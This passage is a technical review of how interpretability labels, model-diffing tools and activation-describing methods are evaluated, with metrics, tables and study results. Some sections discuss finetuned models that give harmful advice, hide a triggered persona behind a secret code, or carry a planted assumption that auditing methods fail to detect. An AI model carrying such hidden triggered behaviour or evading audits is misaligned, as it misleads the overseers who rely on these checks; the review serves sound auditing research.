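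Most of the failures happen because the units are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million inputs, and a label fits those 1,000 plus another 1,000. Half of its predictions of activity are wrong, so its precision and IoU are both 0.5. But it is right about every activating input and about 998,000 of the 999,000 inactive ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.9995. For a perfect label that someone then doubles in breadth, balanced accuracy falls by

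$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active. This is about 0.056 for a feature active on a tenth of inputs, and almost nothing for one active on a thousandth. IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases. Since SAE training pushes features towards being active rarely, this is a common situation for the people who write labels. Boggust and colleagues compute detection, the usual test of whether a label can pick out activating passages, as balanced accuracy. A high detection score is therefore better evidence that a label isn't too narrow than that it isn't too broad.

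Someone who labels a "dog" unit too broadly is more likely to write "mammal" than "dogs and some unrelated objects". So Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with the next category up in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The same metrics passed, though balanced accuracy improved, detecting the broader label for 65% of units instead of none. They also checked how consistently each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones for units whose concept they knew. Correlation did best at 0.88 out of 1, while IoU and F1 reached 0.81 and recall only 0.67.

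Passing both tests is a minimum requirement for a metric. Cosine similarity passes them, but its score for ranking labels correctly fell from about 0.9 to below 0.05 when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation, which doesn't change what a unit responds to. Ordinary correlation was unaffected.

### Why random text hides a broad label

Correlation passes both tests on a random sample of inputs, but it fails the extra labels test when half the inputs are those that activate the unit most strongly and the other half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each, and the share of units on which correlation detected the broader label fell from 99.9% to 60.3%. With so many strong activations in the sample, correlation behaves more like recall.

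Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked through a case. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring method that OpenAI introduced in 2023 used five of the strongest examples and five random ones. The strongest examples all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The only evidence against it would be a random example that contains "2001". If a share $p$ of the text does, the chance of drawing at least one is

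$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With one passage in a thousand, the faulty label would get a perfect score in about 199 cases out of 200.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all with original scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that the label should cover, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also collected text on which the neuron was active and checked whether the label fitted. Average precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. Among these labels, the original score correlated slightly negatively with F1 (−0.1), so a higher score did not mean a better label. The label "days of the week" was both too broad and too narrow for one neuron, which was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence, inactive on "Thursday" in another, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

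This kind of sampling is still used. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the scoring set of SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, as two of the strongest passages, two sampled in proportion to their activation, and ten random ones. The score is accuracy over these 14 passages. If the random passages are all inactive, a label so narrow that the judge picks nothing still scores 10/14, or 71%. A broad label does better, because it fits all four activating passages and loses points only if the other ten include a near miss.

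Test items can also reveal the answer without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they match the label. In runs stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in inactive passages in advance, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. On 500 new features, a counting rule without that information still scored higher than the language models, 0.902 to 0.844.

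When Chen removed the cue, the one model tested scored about the same, so the results don't show that the language models were counting marks. They also don't show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. But the size of such a score is weak evidence about the label. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if it is higher than the score of every rule that ignores the label, and if a label taken from another feature does no better than those rules. One scorer met a similar standard on passages cut at random positions. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the real label and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

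### Near misses as negative examples

The choice of negative examples can matter as much as the choice of metric. In the pet example, we could tell that "animal" was too broad only because the three negative images showed animals. If those three images had shown a car, a bridge and a bowl of soup, "animal" would have had perfect precision, recall and IoU.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that don't activate a feature but are similar to ones that do. They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that these close negatives are more effective at proving them wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the SAE's other features to find close negatives. For each feature, it uses 50 random inactive passages and up to 50 more on which that feature is inactive but one with a similar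 direction is active. For a feature about Dart, these might be passages about another programming language, which the label "programming" would wrongly cover.

Testing on near misses shows where a label's boundary is wrong, but not how often the error will matter in ordinary text. Suppose the label "year 2000 and 2001" wrongly includes 2001. Half the examples drawn from the label will contain "2001", so the test will quickly reveal the error, but "2001" might appear in only one in a thousand of the passages checked by a monitor that relies on the label. To estimate how often the error will matter, researchers have to test on text in its natural proportions or correct for how they chose the sample.

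Researchers can also catch broad labels by writing new text from them. When He and colleagues did this, text written from the label about web development failed to activate the Dart feature. Such tests favour narrow labels, since everything written from "black cats" will activate a feature for cats. Researchers usually compare the new text with passages from an existing dataset, some of which may also contain the concept, so they often use metrics that ignore missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on natural text, then combining them, much as Huang and colleagues did.

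### Several measures at once

FADE, the framework that Puri and colleagues developed, keeps the measures separate. It has four, each with a maximum of 1.

Clarity tests whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the feature. A language model writes passages from the label, and FADE compares their activations with those of random natural passages:

$$G = |\,2\,P(A_c > A_n) - 1\,|$$

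$A_c$ is the activation on a passage written from the label, and $A_n$ is the activation on a random passage. $G$ is 0 if the two groups have the same activations and 1 if their activations don't overlap.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural passages, which a language model first sorts by whether they contain the concept. Purity uses these passages too, but asks whether strong activations occur only where the concept is present. Its formula is average precision,

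$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are precision and recall when only activations above the $j$-th threshold count. (FADE treats the feature as a detector of the concept, so these two have their swapped meanings.) Faithfulness is about the output. FADE sets the feature to different strengths, has the model continue random passages, and measures how much more often the concept appears:

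$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(\mathbf{R}) - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

$R_0$ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is switched off, and $\mathbf{R}$ lists the shares at the other strengths.

The pattern of scores helps to identify whether a label is too broad or too narrow. The feature for "under someone's belt" with the label "belt" had high responsiveness and purity but low clarity, because most sentences written from "belt" don't contain the idiom. A label that names only one of a feature's several triggers has low purity, because the other triggers produce strong activations where the label doesn't fit. The pattern isn't a perfect guide, since another overbroad label in the same study had low responsiveness and purity. The difference may come from the natural text, which reveals that a label is too broad only if the sample includes enough cases that the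 label wrongly covers.

Puri and colleagues compared SAEs of two sizes, trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, using their own labels and those on Neuronpedia.

| Labels | Features in SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
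| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Every score was lower for the larger SAE, whereas Paulo and colleagues had found that labels score higher in larger SAEs. The two results may be compatible. If an explainer labels a calculus feature in the larger SAE "mathematics", the label can still distinguish activating passages from random web text, as "programming" could for Dart, but its clarity will be low. Clarity fell the most in both comparisons, which fits this explanation. But the studies also used different models, labels and judges, so the explanation is only plausible.

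A single score would have hidden some of these faults. Puri and colleagues selected the top 10% of a set of labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by simulation score, which measures how well a language model can predict activations from the label. The selected labels were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Low scores can also mislead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shows eight features whose labels scored 0.6 or less, although the features were active on at least 80% of new passages similar to their known examples. Most of these features looked easy to interpret.

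Kim and colleagues combine three scoring methods with labels from three different explainers and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. This is a reasonable way to decide which labels to read first, but explainers can share a bias, for example if all three work from the same unrepresentative passages.

All these methods depend on a judge, and judges are least reliable on borderline passages, where it is hardest to tell how broad a label should be. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two models agreed on 93% of the passages in which GPT-4o found no trace of the concept, 79% of those in which it found the concept clearly present, and only 45% of those it rated as partially expressing the concept. FADE discards the passages that its judge rates as partial, so its scores mostly reflect clear cases rather than borderline ones.

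### When two labels fit the same texts

All 18 metrics in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues are functions of $a$ and $c$ alone. If two labels fit exactly the same test inputs, they have the same $c$ and therefore the same score on every metric. Suppose a feature is active on Markdown tables, and the test set contains no other tables and no other pipe characters. "Pipe characters between columns" and "information organized for comparison" would then get identical scores, although the first describes characters and the second describes a purpose. More inputs of the same kind wouldn't separate the labels. A tester needs an input that only one of them fits, such as an HTML table, which has no pipes.

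Researchers often find "reasoning" features by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on other text. But worked solutions also share a style, with recurring words and phrases, so a feature for that style would pass the same comparison. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by inserting tokens typical of this style into text that contained no reasoning. They also had a language model write counterexamples, some with the style but no reasoning and others with reasoning in a different style. They found no genuine reasoning features.

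A label is too broad if it fits two features that do different things. Huang and colleagues point out that "numerical values" could describe both a neuron that detects a number and one that helps to compare two numbers. They test what a neuron does by intervening on it. For example, while a model processes "The year after 2023 is", they replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001.

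They could not find a task in which changing a single neuron had this effect. Even when they changed groups of neurons, selecting them by their labels worked about as well as selecting them at random, except for neurons related to numbers. Selecting neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the labels were at least partly at fault. Those labels described neurons in an old model. SAE features do only slightly better on FADE's faithfulness measure, averaging about 0.17, compared with 0.01 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B. Oikarinen and colleagues say that perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework is that it covers only inputs, and that a complete description may need a separate label for the output.

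### Is ordinary language too vague to score?

Huang and colleagues also raised the more basic objection that computing precision or recall requires deciding which inputs a label fits, and ordinary language often doesn't settle this. One of OpenAI's labels was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This could mean only periods, or all such punctuation with periods as the main case, and the two readings lead to opposite predictions about question marks. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might include pasta, mozzarella, both or neither. In conversation, people can clear up such ambiguity by asking what was meant, which isn't possible with a label in a database. Huang and colleagues concluded that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium.

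Boggust and colleagues developed semantic regexes to address this vagueness. These labels scored about the same as the best ordinary ones, which suggests that vagueness isn't the main reason for low scores. The formal notation is also still partly vague, because a judge has to decide which words belong to `[:field political title:]`. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi took a middle course by dividing ordinary-language labels into separate components, and report that this improved the labels' quality.

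A scoring method can also allow for vagueness. In Oikarinen and colleagues' framework, an entry in $c$ can be the fraction of raters who think the label fits. If half of them count mozzarella as a food related to pizza, its entry is 0.5, and correlation can use that number directly. IoU and F1 require yes-or-no entries, so they lose this information.

Huang and colleagues scored 300 ordinary labels. When they checked the test sentences by hand, more than 95% were valid, and they left out the ambiguous ones. The labels could therefore be scored despite their vagueness, but the scores don't cover the ambiguous cases, which are often the ones someone would need to ask about. The person writing the label can settle many of these cases in advance. "Sentence-ending punctuation" and "periods" are both clear enough to test, and a few sentences that end in question marks will show which is right.

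## Describing how one model differs from another

A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, but a hypothesis about how two models differ must also help identify which model wrote an answer. A behaviour can be common in both models' answers, in which case it does not distinguish them. Testing a hypothesis therefore requires measuring both how often the behaviour appears and how reliably it identifies the model. Kempf and colleagues measured both for three pairs of models, and also rated how abstract each hypothesis was.

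### Two routes from answers to hypotheses

For each pair, they collected both models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. They then generated hypotheses in two ways. Neither method needs access to the models' weights or activations, so outsiders can use both on commercial models.

The LLM-based method builds on *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024). Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the two models' answers to a prompt and lists the differences in sentences. Software replaces the model names with a placeholder and groups sentences with similar meanings, so "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same group. Gemini then summarises the shared theme of each group in one testable sentence. The software applies that sentence to whichever model was originally named in most of the group's sentences. It drops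 any group in which neither model accounts for at least 65% of the differences.

The SAE-based method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It runs the two models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE to break the third model's activations into about 65,000 features. It doesn't examine the internals of the two models being compared. A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on any of the answer's tokens. For each feature, the method calculates the share of each compared model's answers that contain it, then keeps the features whose shares differ most. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes new labels for these features and condenses them into hypotheses.

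Jiang and colleagues gave Llama only the answers. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" They still counted only features active on the answer.

The SAE-based and LLM-based methods are likely to produce different levels of abstraction because they start from different units. A language model that reads two answers side by side can compare their tone or length directly. An SAE feature is active on individual tokens, so the SAE-based method can find a habit that runs through a whole answer only if the habit shows up in particular tokens. The prompts reinforce this difference. Jiang and colleagues ask for the "most specific and concise property" that a feature's examples share, while in the LLM-based method the model is prompted for the theme that unites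 a group of differences. Any gap in abstraction between the two methods therefore reflects the wording of the prompts as well as the features.

### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 further prompts. An LLM judge received the hypothesis and the two models' answers in random order, without being told which model the hypothesis was supposed to fit. It chose the answer that showed the behaviour more strongly, or neither. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $w$ the number on which the judge chose the expected model, and $l$ the number on which it chose the other one. Frequency and accuracy are then

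$$f = \frac{w+l}{n} \qquad \text{acc} = \frac{w}{w+l}$$

Frequency measures breadth. An accuracy of 0.5 means that the behaviour says nothing about which model wrote the answer.

Earlier studies combined the two in a single score. With this judge, the score is the number of correct choices minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of prompts. It can be rewritten as

$$\frac{w-l}{n} = \frac{w+l}{n}\cdot\frac{w-l}{w+l} = f\,(2\,\text{acc}-1)$$

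The last step uses the fact that $w/(w+l)$ is the accuracy and $l/(w+l)$ is one minus the accuracy.

A rare but exact difference can get the same combined score as a common but weak one. Suppose one hypothesis applies to 50 of the 500 prompts and identifies the right model every time. Its frequency is 0.1 and its accuracy is 1, which gives a combined score of 0.1. Another applies to all 500 prompts but identifies the right model on only 275. Its frequency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.55, which also gives a combined score of 0.1. A safety auditor would want to know about the rare, exact difference, while the common one identifies the right model only slightly more often than chance.

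### The five-point scale

Kempf and colleagues averaged whole-number abstraction ratings from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4. In the prompt, they told the models to assume that the hypothesis was true and explained that a low rating did not make it a bad hypothesis.

| Rating | What the hypothesis describes | Text needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Particular words, punctuation or small details of formatting | A token |
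| 2 | Word choice and short phrases | A token |
| 3 | The structure of sentences and paragraphs | A sentence |
| 4 | The strategy or reasoning of a whole response | The full response |
| 5 | Broad tendencies, such as how the model handles uncertainty | The full response |

The last column gives the prompt's rule of thumb for doubtful cases. A hypothesis gets a 1 or 2 if you can check it by looking at single tokens, and a 4 or 5 if you have to read the full response.

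The raters also scored three components from 1 to 5. Scope is the size of the pattern, from a single word to the style of a whole interaction. Generality is how widely it applies, from one specific trigger to most interactions. Conceptual depth runs from surface formatting to reasoning and attitudes towards knowledge. The prompt defines the overall rating as the highest level at which the hypothesis "meaningfully operates", and raters decide how to weigh the components rather than averaging them.

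On this scale, the LLM-based method produced more abstract hypotheses for all three pairs of models. Its average ratings ranged from about 3.8 to 4.3, compared with about 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE-based method, whose ratings also varied more. The two methods scored about equally well on frequency and accuracy overall.

### Harmful advice: abstract, exact and rare

In one comparison, the retrained model was the small Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Such training can produce harmful behaviour well beyond finance. The combined scores below are calculated from the published frequencies and accuracies.

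| The retrained Qwen model … | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | LLM | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 | 5.0 |
| gives much shorter answers | LLM | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| makes up facts and details | LLM | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often too simple or confident | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 | 5.0 |
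| uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | SAE | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.07 | 3.33 |

Sorting by combined score would put the hypothesis about harmful advice last, despite its perfect accuracy. Dunlap and colleagues use the same formula and discard any difference that scores below 0.05, so their cut-off would have removed this hypothesis.

An abstract difference can be this rare because few situations trigger the tendency. Most WildChat users don't ask for advice that could go dangerously wrong, and the frequency would probably be much higher on a set of questions about money or medicine. The frequency depends on the prompts as well as the model.

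A rare behavior also provides little evidence. Harmful advice appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts. The judge chose the right model on all 17, but with so few cases, its true accuracy could still be as low as about 80%.

The SAE-based method also produced a hypothesis rated 5.0, so its features don't limit it to describing token patterns. That hypothesis applies to five times as many prompts, presumably because it also covers advice that is merely counter-intuitive or overconfident. Treating 17.2% as the rate of harmful advice would therefore overstate the danger.

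Kempf and colleagues also asked the raters how interesting each difference would be if it were confirmed. The plain statement about harmful advice scored 2.67 out of 5, while the one about connecting words scored 4.33, so the ratings did not bring the more serious finding to the top. The rating criteria included novelty and specificity as well as impact, which may explain the result, but connecting words don't make harmful advice more dangerous. An auditor who read only the highest-rated hypotheses could miss the clearest description of the problem.

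### Tables or pipe characters

In the comparison of the two Gemini versions, the hypothesis about tables was rated 3.0 for abstraction and the one about pipe and hyphen characters 1.33. On new prompts, the two had nearly the same accuracy (96.5% and 95.7%) and similar frequencies. As with two labels that fit the same texts, accuracy and frequency can't show which level of abstraction is better here.

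Jiang and colleagues had found a very similar pair of descriptions when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with nine other models. Their SAE-based method described tables "with vertical bars, header separators", which a judge found in GPT-OSS's answers 38.1 percentage points more often than in those of the closest other model. Another method, which had a language model list differences and then grouped them, described GPT-OSS as using tables to organise and compare information, with a gap of 34.6 points.

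In the same study, the levels of abstraction hardly differ for xAI's Grok-4. The top SAE-based hypothesis was that its responses end with a polite offer of further help (a gap of 46.3 points), and the top hypothesis from grouped differences was that they end by inviting further interaction (46.1 points). An offer of help usually consists of a few stock phrases, so a feature can respond to it directly. SAE-based hypotheses seem closest to the literal text when the behaviour has a distinctive notation, as tables do.

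A more abstract summary can also lose information. The share of Gemini answers with equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% in the stable version to 11.1% in the preview. The SAE-based method identified the increase in mathematical symbols. The LLM-based method captured it only indirectly, in hypotheses that the stable version lacked advanced formatting, which would give a reader no particular reason to check the equations.

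Kempf and colleagues tried a third method that works on tokens alone. They gave both Gemini versions the same partial answers and looked for positions where the models' probabilities for the next token differed most. At position $i$ the score was

$$\text{score}^{(i)} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)} + H_2^{(i)}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the uncertainty favours positions where each model is confident of a different token. The researchers then had both models continue the text from these positions 20 times. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as whether an equation was on its own line or a heading was in bold. The method found where the models diverged but produced no broader description of why.

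### A difference that both methods missed

The remaining comparison was between Gemma 2 9B and the copy retrained to assume its user is a woman. Neither method reported this assumption. Both found that the retrained model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, and the LLM-based method also found that the model made up facts. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training.

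To look for the reason, Kempf and colleagues took the 57 prompts most likely to reveal the assumption that the user is female and sampled 200 answers to each from both models. A judge found signs of this assumption in fewer than 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference between them. A larger test with 513 prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about what to pack for Morocco contained the phrase "especially for women", and the judge counted it as evidence of the assumption in one and as neutral in the other.

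They concluded that the behaviour was too rare on these prompts for a method that uses only the answers to detect it. Questions like the one about a wedding do reveal it, but someone who doesn't already suspect the assumption has no reason to ask them.

An agent that writes its own prompts could in principle come across them. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent questioned both Gemma models for up to ten turns. It reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI, but not the gender assumption. The researchers attribute this to the model organism, which retraining had also changed in ways that were easier to notice. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues more generally that comparing a retrained model with its original fails to isolate the unusual behaviour that auditors are looking for.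 Access to the model's internals may help, because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text can reveal the subject of the training.

For the Gemma pair, the LLM-based hypotheses had an average abstraction rating of 4.17, and most of the published ones were accurate. But high ratings and accuracy are not evidence that a comparison has found the difference that matters, because all the study's measures apply only to hypotheses a method has already produced.

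### What the abstraction rating leaves unclear

A single rating combines scope, generality and depth, even though a hypothesis can score high on one and low on another. The raters could only guess at generality, because they saw the wording of the hypothesis and not the answers. Reporting the three separately would at least show which of them made a rating high, and the measured frequency could replace the guess about generality.

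The instructions are also hard to apply to hypotheses that mix levels. One rule is to rate the highest level that the hypothesis meaningfully reaches, another is to rate its dominant aspect, and a third is to rate word choice as word choice even if it implies something broader. The hypothesis about connecting words in harmful sentences could be rated 1 or 2 under the third rule and 5 under the first. Its three whole-number ratings averaged 3.33, so the raters must have disagreed.

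The amount of text one has to read is a useful but imperfect measure of how much interpretation a claim requires. The claim about shorter answers received a 4.0, although a simple count can check it. The scale also stops at a single response, which often isn't enough to establish a disposition. An answer that recommends a dress for a wedding may reflect an assumption about the user or may be a coincidence, and only a series of answers can show which.

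The choice of raters may also affect the results. Kempf and colleagues say that the absolute scores are hard to interpret but relative rankings remain informative. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give a reason for caution about both. They had old and new versions of three language models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The average score changed between versions, but not always in the same direction. A correction that preserved the order of the scores removed the shift in the average but almost none of the disagreement over individual proposals. If ratings of abstraction behave the same way, a study that uses newer raters could rank the same hypotheses differently. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using the same models to rate old and new hypotheses together.

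Researchers can test how general a hypothesis is instead of rating it. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into contexts, such as groups of questions on related topics. A language model reads answers from the two models being compared in one context and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model then uses the hypothesis to tell the two models' answers apart, first on new prompts from that context and then on prompts from the others. Its performance is measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the AUC falls sharply outside the original context, the hypothesis was too broad or should have named the context.

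One experiment used a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. The hypotheses' average AUC was 0.94 within the original context and 0.88 outside it. For hypotheses that correctly described the persona, the AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. For the others, which tended to describe related but less specific traits, it fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Hypotheses that named the underlying trait thus predicted behavior in new situations better. However, an instructed persona probably affects most of what a model writes, and real training had weaker effects. When the intervention was an edit to a model's factual knowledge, the AUC on one set of prompts was 0.63 within the original context and 0.57 outside it.

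This test measures only how general a hypothesis is. A hypothesis about pipe characters could do well in every context where the models write tables, but it would still describe a token pattern.

### Other tools and the levels they produce

Two other tools work without comparing models' answers. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how much probability two models assign to the words of existing texts. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which teaches a retrained model to describe how its own weights have changed.

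| Tool | Typical description | Text needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| BehaviorBox | "were" after "if you" | A word and its context |
| SAE toolkit of Jiang and colleagues | Tables with vertical bars and header separators | A few tokens or a phrase |
| VibeCheck | A serious tone or frequent humour | Usually a whole answer |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | The topic "Harry Potter" | Several answers |

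Tjuatja and Neubig compare models at the level of words because single tokens are harder to interpret and differ between models, while sentences are a poor unit for code or formulas and could hide smaller trends. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a numerical representation of each word's context combined with the two models' probabilities for the word. A language model then labels the features on which the models' probabilities clearly differ. Some of these features are very narrow, such as tabs that follow another tab in a story. The researchers group them, partly by hand, into wider categories such as dialogue or the formatting of archives, so the broader descriptions are a human summary rather than a measurement.

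BehaviorBox measures how well models predict text, which is closer to a skill than to a disposition. A model that predicts archaic spelling well in an old novel won't necessarily use archaic spelling itself. When Tjuatja and Neubig checked eight of their differences in text that the models wrote freely, six appeared there as well. All eight concerned particular strings, such as tabs or quotation marks, so the check doesn't show whether differences in broader categories would also appear.

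VibeCheck describes a difference as an axis with a low and a high end, such as from formal to friendly. Dunlap and colleagues word its prompt to get axes that people can easily interpret, and they want the axes to help predict which answers users prefer. They give "frequent use of the letter 'e'" as an example of a difference that could identify a model but would be unlikely to matter to users. These criteria favour style and tone over token patterns, although the axes also included typographic emphasis and the use of personal pronouns when they compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

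A more literal description didn't guarantee agreement between VibeCheck's two judges, both of which were language models. Their agreement (measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.62 for humour but only 0.32 for the use of personal pronouns, even though pronouns can be counted. A simple program could more easily compare how often two long answers use "I", "we" and "you". People comparing ChatGPT's answers with human ones had noticed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks closely to the question, but VibeCheck missed both traits. Repeated runs of VibeCheck can also produce different lists of axes.

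In Diff Interpretation Tuning, the answers used in training set the description's level of abstraction. Goel and colleagues created thousands of retrained models whose correct descriptions they knew. Some had a hidden persona that kept mentioning a favourite topic, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. Each of the others had learned from invented news stories that all fitted one headline. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes such a model answer either "What topic have you been trained on?" or a similar question about the headline.

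Each adapter worked well only for its own kind of description. On a five-point scale of similarity to the right answer, the adapter for topics scored 4.76 on topics and 1.25 on headlines in one model. The adapter for headlines scored 4.22 on headlines and 1.22 on topics. The researchers had a language model convert the answers to the right format before scoring, so differences in length or phrasing don't fully explain the low scores. More varied training data might help. For now, users must choose the kind of description before they know how the model has changed.

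The adapter can also name a behaviour without identifying when it occurs. When Goel and colleagues trained it to report the secret code instead of the topic, it failed in all 100 test cases for each of five models. The description "Harry Potter" names the right behaviour but is far too broad, because an auditor told only that would expect the topic to come up in ordinary conversations, where the model never mentions it.

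Google DeepMind's agents had a similar weakness, even though they were instructed to state exactly when a difference occurs, neither too narrowly nor too broadly. The researchers tested them on models with planted rules, and gave half marks for a behaviour or a condition that was correct but too narrow. For example, an agent earned half marks for reporting that a model writes "maths" instead of "math" if the rule was to use British English throughout. The agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition, though this may depend on the rules the researchers chose. In one test, a model changed its usual indentation in Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported the indentation correctly but left out the animal, so a reader would wrongly expect the change in all Python code.

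## Reading activations in free text: vague answers and false details

Activation oracles and NLAs describe activations, sometimes from a single token, in free text. A description of the same activation could be a quotation from the passage, its topic or a guess about what the model is trying to do. Vague answers and false details are both common, and trying to reduce one can make the other worse, so users have to decide what level of detail they can trust.

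### How researchers train an oracle

To build an oracle, Karvonen and colleagues add an adapter to a copy of the target model. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, where software inserts the target's activations. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the target's, the result is

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \|\mathbf{h}_i\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}$$

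The target's activation supplies only a direction, which the formula rescales to the length of the oracle's own activation.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the target model was following an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In most, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

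These tasks range from exact tokens to the style of a whole conversation. A user's question can therefore lead to an answer at any level of abstraction, and an open question such as "What is the model thinking about?" doesn't specify one. The oracle also wasn't trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

### How researchers train an NLA

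The two models in an NLA are the verbalizer $V$, which writes a text $z$ for an activation $h$, and the reconstructor $R$. Training minimises their average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\,\big]$$

Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. The three Claude NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reached 0.6 to 0.8.

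This loss does not require the text to be true, readable or at a particular level of abstraction. A verbalizer could score well by copying the source passage, or by writing gibberish that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The suggested features ranged from an unclosed bracket to genre and narrative momentum, and the last feature in each list had to describe the final token. The researchers trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on these lists before the main training. The style of the lists persisted, so the usual mixture of levels in NLA texts comes in large part from the prompt given to Opus.

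The input also affects how closely the descriptions follow the literal text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a variant that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version, though the loss was the same.

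*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) notes that users judge natural language autoencoders (NLAs) mainly by their reconstruction score, and asks what that score indicates about individual claims. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), the score shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can also contain that information.

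A true description can also go unrewarded, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. When all activations and reconstructions have length 1, the lowest expected loss for a text $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

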